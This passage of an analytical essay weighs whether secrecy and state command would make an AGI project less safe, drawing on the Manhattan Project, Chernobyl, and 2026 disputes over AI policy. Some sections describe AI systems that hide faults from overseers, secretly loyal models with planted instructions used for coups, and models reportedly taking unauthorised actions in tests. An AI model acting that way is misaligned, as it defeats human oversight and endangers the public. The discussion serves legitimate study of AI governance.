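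Stolen weights are also like a stolen laboratory culture, because a thief needs only one copy to make more. But a cap on outgoing data makes weights much harder to steal, while a laboratory can do little to stop someone leaving with a vial in a pocket. An AI project can therefore get more protection from technical barriers, and may need less of the secrecy about its purpose that caused trouble in biology.

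The biological record is a poor guide to AI in some other ways. The convention made a hidden offensive programme a clear violation, but no treaty forbids a country to build AGI. Inspectors with full access to an AI project might therefore confirm a rival's worst fears without finding a violation. AI companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, as Pfizer did, so their secrecy is weaker evidence of hostile plans. Finally, a very large data centre could not be hidden as the Soviet programme was, among vaccine plants and veterinary institutes.

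The biggest difference is how much each side thought it could lose. The Soviet defence ministry was not enthusiastic about the new programme, whose delivery systems could have reached no part of the United States except Alaska. Washington could tolerate years of doubt about Soviet laboratories because it did not expect biological weapons to decide the Cold War, but a government that thought AGI would be decisive would be less patient.

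## What does secrecy do to the people inside a project?

Yudkowsky may have been thinking of a project's own staff when he wrote that seeking military-grade security changes mindsets for the worse. He gave no examples, but secret weapons projects suggest three ways this could happen. People who know only part of a problem may miss a dangerous mistake. Someone who thinks the project is reckless may have nobody to tell. And people who work at a secured site for years may come to see their work differently. The evidence is strongest for missed mistakes and weakest for changed outlooks.

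### Green water at Oak Ridge

General Groves wanted each worker on the Manhattan Project to know only what their job required. Los Alamos designed the bomb, while factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, and most had no idea what they were making.

Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 was in their samples, even though Los Alamos sent them instructions. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalls that his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army objected because it wanted to keep what Los Alamos knew in one place. Segrè went anyway and saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution. When he asked, they said they would handle the purified material the same way, unaware that this might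 be dangerous.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. But its officers didn't know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. Feynman estimated that in water, about a hundredth of the amount is enough for a chain reaction. Radiation from such a reaction could have killed the people nearby, though the reaction would not have destroyed Oak Ridge.

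Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be stored together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. There he found boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of a wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the people in the two rooms were adding to a single pile without knowing it. The simple remedy was to put cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in the solutions and space out the boxes.

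A colonel wanted Feynman to give the Oak Ridge plant a list of safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain. Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had told him to say the part about responsibility if the plant's best technical people weren't at the meeting. According to Chemjobber (2013), a chemistry blog that retells the story, Oak Ridge listened.

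Feynman told this story decades later and liked to entertain, and he exaggerated when he said the plant would have blown up. But there was a real danger of a chain reaction. In 1958, long after the bomb had stopped being a secret, one started at Oak Ridge when uranium solution drained into a drum, and eight workers were exposed to radiation. Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, also describes how compartmentalisation caused practical problems for the people running the site.

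Compartmentalisation did much less harm to routine work. Young women, many of them just out of school, ran Oak Ridge's separating machines by keeping needles on dials within a certain range, without knowing what the machines did. When managers compared them with trained physicists, the women produced more, because the physicists kept stopping to investigate small irregularities. Ignorance may do little harm in a job like this until something happens that the designers didn't foresee, but people who check the safety of an AI system are mostly looking for such things.

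### The reactor fault that operators didn't understand

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design cooled by boiling water. It had two faults that made each other worse. In some conditions, more steam sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The rods meant to stop the reaction also had graphite sections that displaced water as they moved, so if operators had pulled the rods almost all the way out, an emergency shutdown would at first speed up the reaction in the lower part of the reactor.

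In 1975, an accident at Leningrad in an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, hinted at problems with the design. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of that accident because the organisations running Soviet reactors didn't exchange information.

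After the Leningrad accident, the authorities required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor or shut it down. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the reactor, and didn't realise that the emergency shutdown also depended on it. Soviet calculations after the disaster, which the IAEA published, show that a shutdown strongly slowed the reaction when the equivalent of about 30 rods was in place, but sped it up for the first eight seconds when there were only 7.

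The operators let the margin fall below 15. They had to calculate it from a set of instruments or wait several minutes for a computer to do so, and their procedures didn't tell them that it affected the emergency shutdown. If they had understood the rule, they might still have taken the risk, but they would have known what it was. Feynman had warned the colonel about this danger.

It is less clear that secrecy was to blame. The IAEA's experts wrote of a lack of communication, which could come from secrecy, bureaucracy or neglect. The blog post *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* goes further, claiming that officials treated at least thirteen serious reactor accidents as state secrets and kept information about them even from managers and operators. That would explain why staff at Chernobyl knew so little about Leningrad, but the post is a much weaker source than the IAEA.

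Secrecy can't explain why nobody fixed the control rods, because people who could have acted were warned about the problem and ignored the warning. Engineers discovered the fault in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and saw it again while starting up the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes that he never made. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

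Concealment did more obvious damage to the investigation. In August 1986 Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules, and they did not mention the fault in the rods. A Soviet commission later found that reports to the government had identified design defects by early June. The IAEA's experts accepted the Soviet account at the time but in 1992 shifted much of the blame to the design. Western analysts seem to have been the first to suggest publicly that the rods had worsened the surge. Hiding the fault did not stop Soviet engineers from fixing it. But outsiders had worked out the fault even with poor data, and they might have done so before the accident if they had had the chance.

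### An aircraft few officials could inspect

The main losses in the A-12 programme, which was developing a stealth attack aircraft for the US Navy, were money and time. Only people on a restricted list could see the details of this "special access" programme. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, told Congress that it was more or less on track. Weeks later the contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, told the Navy that they would miss their deadline and exceed the maximum price. By the time Cheney cancelled the programme in January 1991, the Navy had paid more than $2 billion and received no aircraft.

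A Navy inquiry found that a cost analyst had forecast a large overrun, but managers had relied on more optimistic figures. Restricted access made the overrun easier to hide, because few officials outside the programme could compare the analyst's forecasts with what managers told their superiors. The inquiry blamed a culture that discouraged bad news. Secrecy didn't create the managers' motive, and many weapons programmes with no special secrecy have also hidden overruns for years.

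The managers of an AI project would have similar motives if a failed safety test threatened to delay the model they had promised. If an ordinary company released a faulty model, customers and competitors would probably find at least some of the faults, but a project that never released its model would have to find them all itself.

### Seventy signatures

Feynman joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Alsos team had good evidence that no German bomb was coming, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. Feynman said late in life that he had been wrong not to reconsider his work then.

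Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, reconsidered his work on the bomb and left in late 1944, after hearing that the Germans had given up on building one. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. American security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure gave them no reason to reconsider their own work.

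Secrecy explains only part of their silence, though. Everyone at Los Alamos knew about the German surrender, and the work went on. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat suggested other reasons. Some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some wanted to end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some worried about their careers. Projects without secrecy also build momentum like this.

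Dissent was more common at the project's laboratory in Chicago, which had finished most of its work. In June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck wrote a report warning that the United States would lose other countries' trust and start an arms race if it used the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee proposed first showing the bomb to international observers in an uninhabited place. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the war secretary, so it was left with an aide. Days later four scientists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, said they could see no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on a military target.

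In July Leó Szilárd tried to get a petition to President Truman, signed by 70 people at the Chicago laboratory, including himself. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities. Szilárd had to send the petition through official channels. Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later. Szilárd had also asked Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer objected and Teller dropped the idea.

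The 70 didn't speak for everyone. The laboratory's director polled 150 of its scientists that month. Fifteen per cent chose whatever use would be most effective militarily, and only 2% wanted to keep the bomb secret and unused. The largest group, 46%, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Some may have meant a harmless explosion and others an attack on a city. The scientists polled had little chance to discuss the options.

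Secrecy left the objectors dependent on the people they disagreed with. They could not publish their arguments or approach Congress without breaking the law and telling Japan about the bomb, and the Army decided when their petition would reach Truman. He would probably have used the bomb even if he had read the petition, since his advisers had already considered a demonstration and rejected it.

### Life at a weapons laboratory

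The best-known study of how secret work affects scientists' outlook is by Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had once worked for the anti-nuclear movement. In the late 1980s he studied people at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. He had no clearance and couldn't watch them work, so he lived in the town, went to the scientists' churches and social events, and interviewed them and the people who protested against them.

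In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson describes secrecy as part of how newcomers became weapons scientists. They waited while investigators looked into their past, received a badge whose colour showed where they could go, and learned not to discuss their work at home. He thought these rules set the scientists apart from other people and drew them closer to one another. A scientist with doubts about a weapon could discuss the details only with colleagues who had already come to terms with building such weapons.

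Gusterson found that some of the laboratory's scientists were liberals, and a few had opposed the Vietnam War. Many said they had come for interesting problems, good equipment or a steady salary. But most shared the belief that nuclear weapons existed to prevent war, and that designing them was therefore a decent thing to do.

The laboratory may have taught them this belief if they had arrived without strong views about weapons. But Gusterson relied on what they remembered, and people can misremember what they used to think. Self-selection could also explain the belief, since anyone who strongly objected to nuclear weapons would not have applied, and those who changed their minds could leave. Gusterson did not interview the same people before they joined and again years later, which would have separated the laboratory's influence from self-selection.

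Gusterson did not compare the weapons scientists he studied with scientists who did harmless work in secret or dangerous work in the open. People who build weapons have a reason to believe that weapons keep the peace, whether or not their work is secret. AI researchers likewise have a reason to believe that their company is careful, even when they can discuss it freely. So Gusterson's fieldwork makes it plausible that secrecy changes how scientists think, but it can't show how much of the change is due to secrecy.

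Self-selection could still harm an AI project. If a company adopted the SL5 draft's questionnaires, travel rules and constant supervision, some of its researchers would leave. Those who most dislike such controls may be the most willing to tell a manager he is wrong. The company could end up with a more obedient staff even if nobody's opinions changed.

### Inventors under secrecy orders

The statistical evidence is better on how secrecy affects people's choice of work. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines American inventions during the Second World War. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret and could withhold the patent indefinitely. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 they could go to prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, on inventions ranging from radar to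 synthetic rubber, and in November 1945 it cancelled nearly all those still in force.

Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives. He left out patents from the Manhattan Project, most of which stayed secret after the war. To measure the effect on inventors, he compared prewar and postwar patenting by patent holders who had at least one prewar patent and at least one wartime secrecy order. If secrecy drove them away from a field, those with a larger share of secret applications should have been less likely to return to it.

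| Patent holders | Change in the chance of patenting in the same field in 1946–50, if all wartime applications in it were secret rather than almost none |
| --- | --- |
| All | 27 percentage points lower |
| Without government research contracts | 40 points lower |
| With government research contracts | No detectable effect |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | 67 points lower |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | No detectable effect |

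The overall effect was still about 25 points in 1956–60, more than a decade after the orders ended. Gross found the biggest effect among small firms, which suggests that they moved their research elsewhere. Some firms may have kept inventing and stopped applying for patents, but if that were the main explanation, the effect would probably have been biggest among large firms, which usually find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

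Secrecy also held back people who might have built on the hidden inventions. Among secret patents from inventors without government contracts, those filed in 1945, which stayed hidden only for months, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940. The gap came mostly from citations in patents for inventions made three or four years later, and then faded. But the policy did protect the inventions, as new technical terms from secret patents rarely appeared in books or other patents until after the war.

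Gross measured what inventors did, not what they thought. His findings suggest that a closed AI project could keep working well, since secrecy did no detectable harm to the government's contractors, who had a customer and could get permission to share inventions with suppliers. Safety researchers outside the project would fare worse because they could not study its best models or build on its methods, and some might turn to other problems for good.

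### Talking freely inside the fence

Los Alamos was secret and built a working bomb in a little over two years. It succeeded partly because Oppenheimer resisted compartmentalisation within the laboratory. He held a weekly meeting where scientists from every group could hear about the main problems, although Groves thought this was a security risk. In Feynman's account, Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, came looking for someone to argue with and was pleased when Feynman, who had just received his doctorate, told him he was crazy.

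Feynman also saw how much a newcomer could contribute. Before Los Alamos opened, his boss sent him to Chicago to learn about each group's problems. While one physicist was explaining a calculation that had held his group up for three months, Feynman suggested another method, and they solved it in half an hour. A strictly compartmentalised project would not have let him hear about the problem.

Understanding the purpose of their work helped people with simpler jobs too. Young soldiers operated the calculating machines at Los Alamos, at first without knowing what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. Feynman later recalled that they had solved three problems in the nine months before they were told and nine in the three months after. They also had better methods by then, so knowing the purpose doesn't account for the whole speedup.

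This openness made the laboratory's secrets easier to steal. Klaus Fuchs worked in Bethe's division and could learn about much more than his own task. A project that copied Oppenheimer's approach would find more of its mistakes, but it would also lose more secrets if one of its trusted scientists was a spy.

Sharing information freely inside a project would not prevent every mistake. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents with the same piece of plutonium in 1945 and 1946, though both knew why it was dangerous. In 1954 the laboratory's designers expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody had kept the relevant physics from the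 designers, but a reviewer from outside might have questioned the assumption they shared.

The freedom to discuss physics did not extend to what the government should do with the bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos held a meeting about the bomb's effect on the world, but Oppenheimer persuaded many of them that they should finish the bomb. When Szilárd's petition arrived, Oppenheimer kept it from circulating. Openness inside a project helps it build what it set out to build, but may do little for people who think the project should stop.

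### How many people would check an AGI?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that AI companies are heading for something worse than Los Alamos. He guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expects this gap to grow as companies approach AGI, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. He also expects companies to need fewer people, because AI systems will be doing much of the research.

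Kokotajlo predicts that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people responsible for finding out whether the most advanced systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak. If the president was already involved, he would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

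A small group would be especially risky because some faults lead an AI to stop people from noticing and correcting them. Kokotajlo distinguishes these from ordinary faults, and a single one could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than its overseers. He thinks secrecy would most likely result in an AI with the wrong aims that the people in charge believe to be safe, partly because they would not want to think they had been taking huge risks.

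Having more reviewers could make a project much more likely to find a hidden flaw. If each reviewer had an independent 2% chance of spotting it, 30 reviewers would have about a 45% chance of finding it between them, and 300 would have more than a 99% chance. Kokotajlo thinks openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. But reviewers who have the same training, tools and assumptions are not independent. If all 300 would overlook the flaw for the same reason, adding more people like them would not help much, though adding a few with different ideas might. Finding a flaw is also useless if the people in charge do nothing about it, as Chernobyl shows.

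Small groups sometimes get the answer right. Before the first atomic test, a few physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. Kokotajlo uses the same example but expects disputes about AGI to involve fewer calculations and more speculation. The physicists had well-tested laws, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's aims from its training.

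His argument is a forecast, and no AGI project exists to test it against. One part of it is supported by OpenAI's use of information "tents" to restrict what its researchers may tell each other. But no public evidence shows that the tents caused anyone to miss a safety problem. OpenAI also released o1, the model from the Strawberry tent, so outsiders could look for faults that its staff had missed, which they could not do with a model that was never released.

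### Employees who can still speak

AI researchers who want to object are in a much better position today than Szilárd was. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 people signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They didn't have to send it through their managers, and anyone could read it.

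The letter may have had some effect. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response, while they investigated unauthorised actions their models had taken during tests. The incidents alone gave them good reason to pause, so it is hard to know how much the letter contributed. Both companies were reportedly also working on more powerful models. Still, executives at these companies could hardly avoid knowing about the letter, whereas Szilárd's petition never reached the person it was meant for.

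Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a wave of researchers who quit or went public with their concerns in February. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PBS reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By contrast, when Rotblat left Los Alamos, he couldn't tell his colleagues why.

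Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Two people's accounts are weak evidence about a whole industry, but if they are right, staff hold back even without military-grade security. Commercial pressure and the wish to sound sensible may be enough to keep people quiet.

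A more secure project could close off some of the ways staff now object. Under the SL5 draft, employees at the most sensitive level accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Coxon's general warning about AI would not help anyone steal a model, so a project could guard its weights closely and still allow warnings like it. But an employee who wanted to warn the public that a particular unreleased model had failed a safety test would have to reveal something about what the model could do. If the government had classified that information, the employee could go to prison for revealing it.

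## Who would command a state-protected AI project?

Only a state can imprison an employee for revealing a test result. Yudkowsky's command premise is that a state strong enough to protect an AI project would probably command it poorly. This premise matters much less if the project can manage without the state, or can accept its help without being under its command.

### What a company can't provide

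The state's advantage in vetting is smaller than it looks. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited", but government vetting has problems too. Security professionals told Gladstone AI, the American consultancy behind *America's Superintelligence Project*, that the Top Secret clearance process is too slow and ignores useful public information. Investigators may never find a criminal record from one county if the person has moved across the country. Gladstone AI thinks well-chosen private firms could do better checks much faster, though it would still want the government to recognise the results and protect companies from lawsuits when they dismiss someone who fails.

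Counter-intelligence is harder to do privately. A company can watch its own staff, but it can't tap a foreign spy agency's communications, and American law forbids it to break into an attacker's computers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which security measures mattered most in *AI Security Priorities*. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents second. Employees of Irregular, a company that sells security testing, co-wrote the paper. Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, though it can't sell deterrence, the top-ranked measure.

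A company can't defend a data centre against missiles either. SL5 is about preventing theft, so the threat of missiles doesn't make the state necessary for SL5. But a project that also needs protection from open attack will depend on the armed forces.

So a company needs the state mainly for intelligence and deterrence, and states already provide both to private businesses without taking command of them. American agencies warn banks and power companies about foreign hackers, and the armed forces would defend a private power station in a war.

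### How help becomes control

American arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin build secret aircraft in guarded factories, but their own executives run the business. The government inspects the factories, requires senior managers to hold clearances, and can make a foreign-owned firm put approved American outsiders on its board. As the main customer, it also largely decides what the firms build. It would have less of this influence over an AI company with millions of other customers, unless the company moved its best model onto an isolated network where those customers could not use it.

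Security clearances give the government a say in who works on a project. Oppenheimer lost his in 1954, after a hearing that considered his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb as well as his old Communist associations. The decision ended his influence as a government adviser on nuclear policy. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not review the reasons for refusing one. If officials found an AI company's head of safety too cautious, they could remove him from classified work by revoking his clearance, even if the government owned no part of the company.

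A government contract can turn a company's research into a state secret. Under ordinary American rules, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A company that develops a training method with its own money can normally publish it. If it does the same work under a classified contract, officials can decide who may learn about the method, including which outside safety researchers.

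Emergency powers don't require the company's consent. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that under the Defense Production Act the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. Without nationalising any company, a president could take most of the computing power for a government project and prevent anyone else from training a leading model. She adds that whether this would work is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. During the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

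Regulation is another route. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that companies report their security measures to the government and that training runs stop if they break the rules. Officials could then forbid some activities without being able to choose a project's goals.

The government could use emergency powers or regulation against a company with poor security too, but clearances and contracts give it power only over companies that work with it.

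### Secrets from birth

In 1946 Congress had to decide what to do in peacetime with the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against a bill they thought would give the armed forces too much control, and helped to defeat it. Instead, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that August, gave the project's factories and laboratories to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

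The Act also created a category of secrets called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would be safe. The law applied even if no official had marked the information as secret, and it seemed to cover even a private citizen's own ideas, so people called such information "born secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to harm the United States could face execution.

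In his 2021 book *Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how the law became so strict. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill favoured the free exchange of scientific information. Congress tightened it after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The final Act even cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that private companies could own reactors, but restricted data is still a legal category. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after about six months, when a newspaper printed similar information.

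This is good evidence that emergency secrecy can outlast the emergency. It is weaker evidence about who would command an AI project, because the government had owned the bomb project from the start. AI companies own their methods, and thousands of people already know the older ones. Congress would have to pass a new law to make privately developed methods secret from the moment they are created, and companies would probably challenge it as a restriction on free speech.

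### Rules that outsiders can't read

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that developers may volunteer a model for evaluation. If its hacking abilities pass a threshold, the government gets access to it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Agencies including the NSA set the threshold with a classified test. The government also helps choose the partners, and the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

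The order rules out mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the reviews compulsory. It also quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

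The administration finished the detailed framework in August, but the official who confirmed this would not say what was in it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that most open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, did not get a preview. The White House had not published it by 13 October. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and says it is unclear which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether companies may still share models with other governments.

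Officials who can influence when a model comes out and who gets it first have leverage over its developer, and outsiders can't check whether they use that leverage fairly. But nothing public suggests that the framework lets officials decide what a company trains or how carefully. The framework is also weak evidence that protection leads to control, because it arose from fear of what released models could do to other people's computers, and nobody offered the companies protection in return for joining. There may be good reasons to keep the test secret, because a developer who knew the threshold could aim just below it, but that wouldn't explain hiding the rules for choosing partners.

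### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is more direct evidence of what a military customer wants. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down over concerns that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 the administration accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers.

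The department relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge considered the designation "unlawful retaliation". But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

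The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but considered its motives irrelevant. They held that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that this broad reading could let the government act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs, even if they have no hostile intent.

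Yudkowsky's definition of a trustworthy commander rules out anyone who would undo a project's safety measures. In this case a military customer punished a supplier for keeping its restrictions, and a court allowed the punishment. That gives the command premise some support. But the dispute was about how customers may use Claude, not about alignment, and armed forces have good reasons to want AI that does what they intend. An elected government can also reasonably object when a private supplier decides which lawful operations the government may carry out.

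The ruling also shows the limits of the government's leverage. The department can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it for department work. But the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government or give the department power over the company's research or management. Anthropic could refuse the department because it had other customers, and it could sue in open court. Refusing would be much harder for a company whose staff needed government clearances and whose best model was in a government building.

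### What would the commander want?

Gladstone AI supports a national project, but its plan shows how protection could change a project's aims. The special forces and intelligence veterans it interviewed said that defences alone could not protect such a project. They wanted a counter-intelligence team that would seek out threats and act against them, including with offensive operations. Gladstone AI therefore wants the project to include offensive operations from the start. The project would disrupt Chinese AI development, and one of its main objectives would be to build AI tools that let the United States do this. Gladstone AI blacked out most of its description of these tools.

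Under this plan, a company that asked for protection could end up supplying the means to attack Chinese data centres. The people Gladstone AI interviewed had spent their careers on such operations, which may explain why they considered these attacks essential. But people with the same background would probably run a national project's security.

State command could also make an AI project harder to stop. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, considered a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. In January 1950 Truman went ahead anyway, after a final meeting of about seven minutes with his officials. He asked whether the Russians could build one, and they said yes. He may have been right to proceed, because Soviet physicists were already working on theirs. Still, the advisers' expertise and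 official channel to the government did not outweigh the fear of coming second. Hadshar and Davidson expect that an AGI project founded to beat China would have the same difficulty stopping.

A government that wants to stop can do so more thoroughly than a group of competing companies can. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he ended a whole programme with one decision. But his advisers thought the weapons had little military value, and few officials would think that of AGI.

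### How many people does a coup need?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove an old check on power. Anyone seizing a government has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a coup leader needs only the AI and a few helpers.

They describe several ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally, keep the most capable systems for a small circle, or build systems whose loyalty is hidden. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises this last danger. Like a human spy, a secretly loyal AI would seem to respect the law while working for its real masters, and developers might unknowingly build a whole AI workforce from a few compromised systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that insiders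 could plant instructions in the AI that controls a country's armed forces.

Some SL5 measures, such as requiring two people to be present and letting the machines run only code that staff have tested and signed, would make it harder for a single engineer to plant a secret loyalty. But the head of the project could order others to do it and limit who may examine the model. Compartmentalisation would make this easier, since each team would see only part of the change.

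Private companies face the same danger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model, and the executive gradually uses it for their own ends. An executive would have to overcome the police and the army, while a president already commands the armed forces. But Congress, the courts and the press watch a president, who would probably find it harder to use a model for months without outsiders knowing.

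### Who could get a clearance?

State command would also determine who could work on the project. Normally only American citizens can get a security clearance. A Limited Access Authorization lets some foreigners see particular secrets, but not Top Secret material.

Nobody has published a count of foreign nationals at the leading AI companies, but two sources allow a rough estimate. A senior researcher at one of the companies told Gladstone AI that "well over 50%" of its researchers were born abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top group working at American institutions, about 37% had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. This suggests up to about 63% came from abroad, although where someone studied is only a rough guide to nationality.

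Some of these people have since become American citizens, which lets them apply for a clearance. We assume that 20% to 40% have become citizens in the results below.

| Share of researchers from abroad | Share of those who are now citizens | Share who can't get an ordinary clearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 63% | 40% | 38% |
| 63% | 20% | 50% |

So a third to a half of researchers might be ineligible. The government could also refuse some citizens because they have close relatives in China. Not everyone on a project needs access to secrets, but those without it would be of limited use in research or safety testing.

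Gladstone AI wants to expand Limited Access Authorization and find better ways to vet foreign researchers. The Manhattan Project made similar exceptions. Enrico Fermi, an Italian, was officially an enemy alien until October 1942, less than two months before his team started the world's first nuclear reactor. The project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, another foreign-born scientist, who was a spy.

Excluding people has risks too. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a Communist. The US government kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its missile programme. An AI project that sent away hundreds of Chinese researchers could lose much of its talent to its main rival.

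### Are companies any more trustworthy?

The present alternative to state command is command by executives who are racing one another, not the ideal that Yudkowsky compares it with in his premise. OpenAI's board was set up to overrule commercial interests in favour of humanity's, but its first attempt to remove the chief executive failed. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were on their way out.

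People inside the companies have also told Gladstone AI that they distrust their leaders. One researcher said the chief executive of a leading company was power-hungry and would probably sacrifice national security interests for a better chance of controlling superintelligence. Most others Gladstone AI asked about this executive broadly agreed. A former OpenAI researcher said the company's new board only pretended to oversee it, though some current employees disagreed. These are anonymous opinions, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to investigators. But Gladstone AI also heard dozens of times, from companies and government, that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn.

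Governments have checks that companies lack. Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse to fund a project, and inspectors can demand documents. Courts can rule against the government, as a judge did in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, though another court later upheld the parallel designation. The state can also put a project under civilian command. In 1948 the American armed forces asked for custody of the country's atomic bombs, but Truman left them with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

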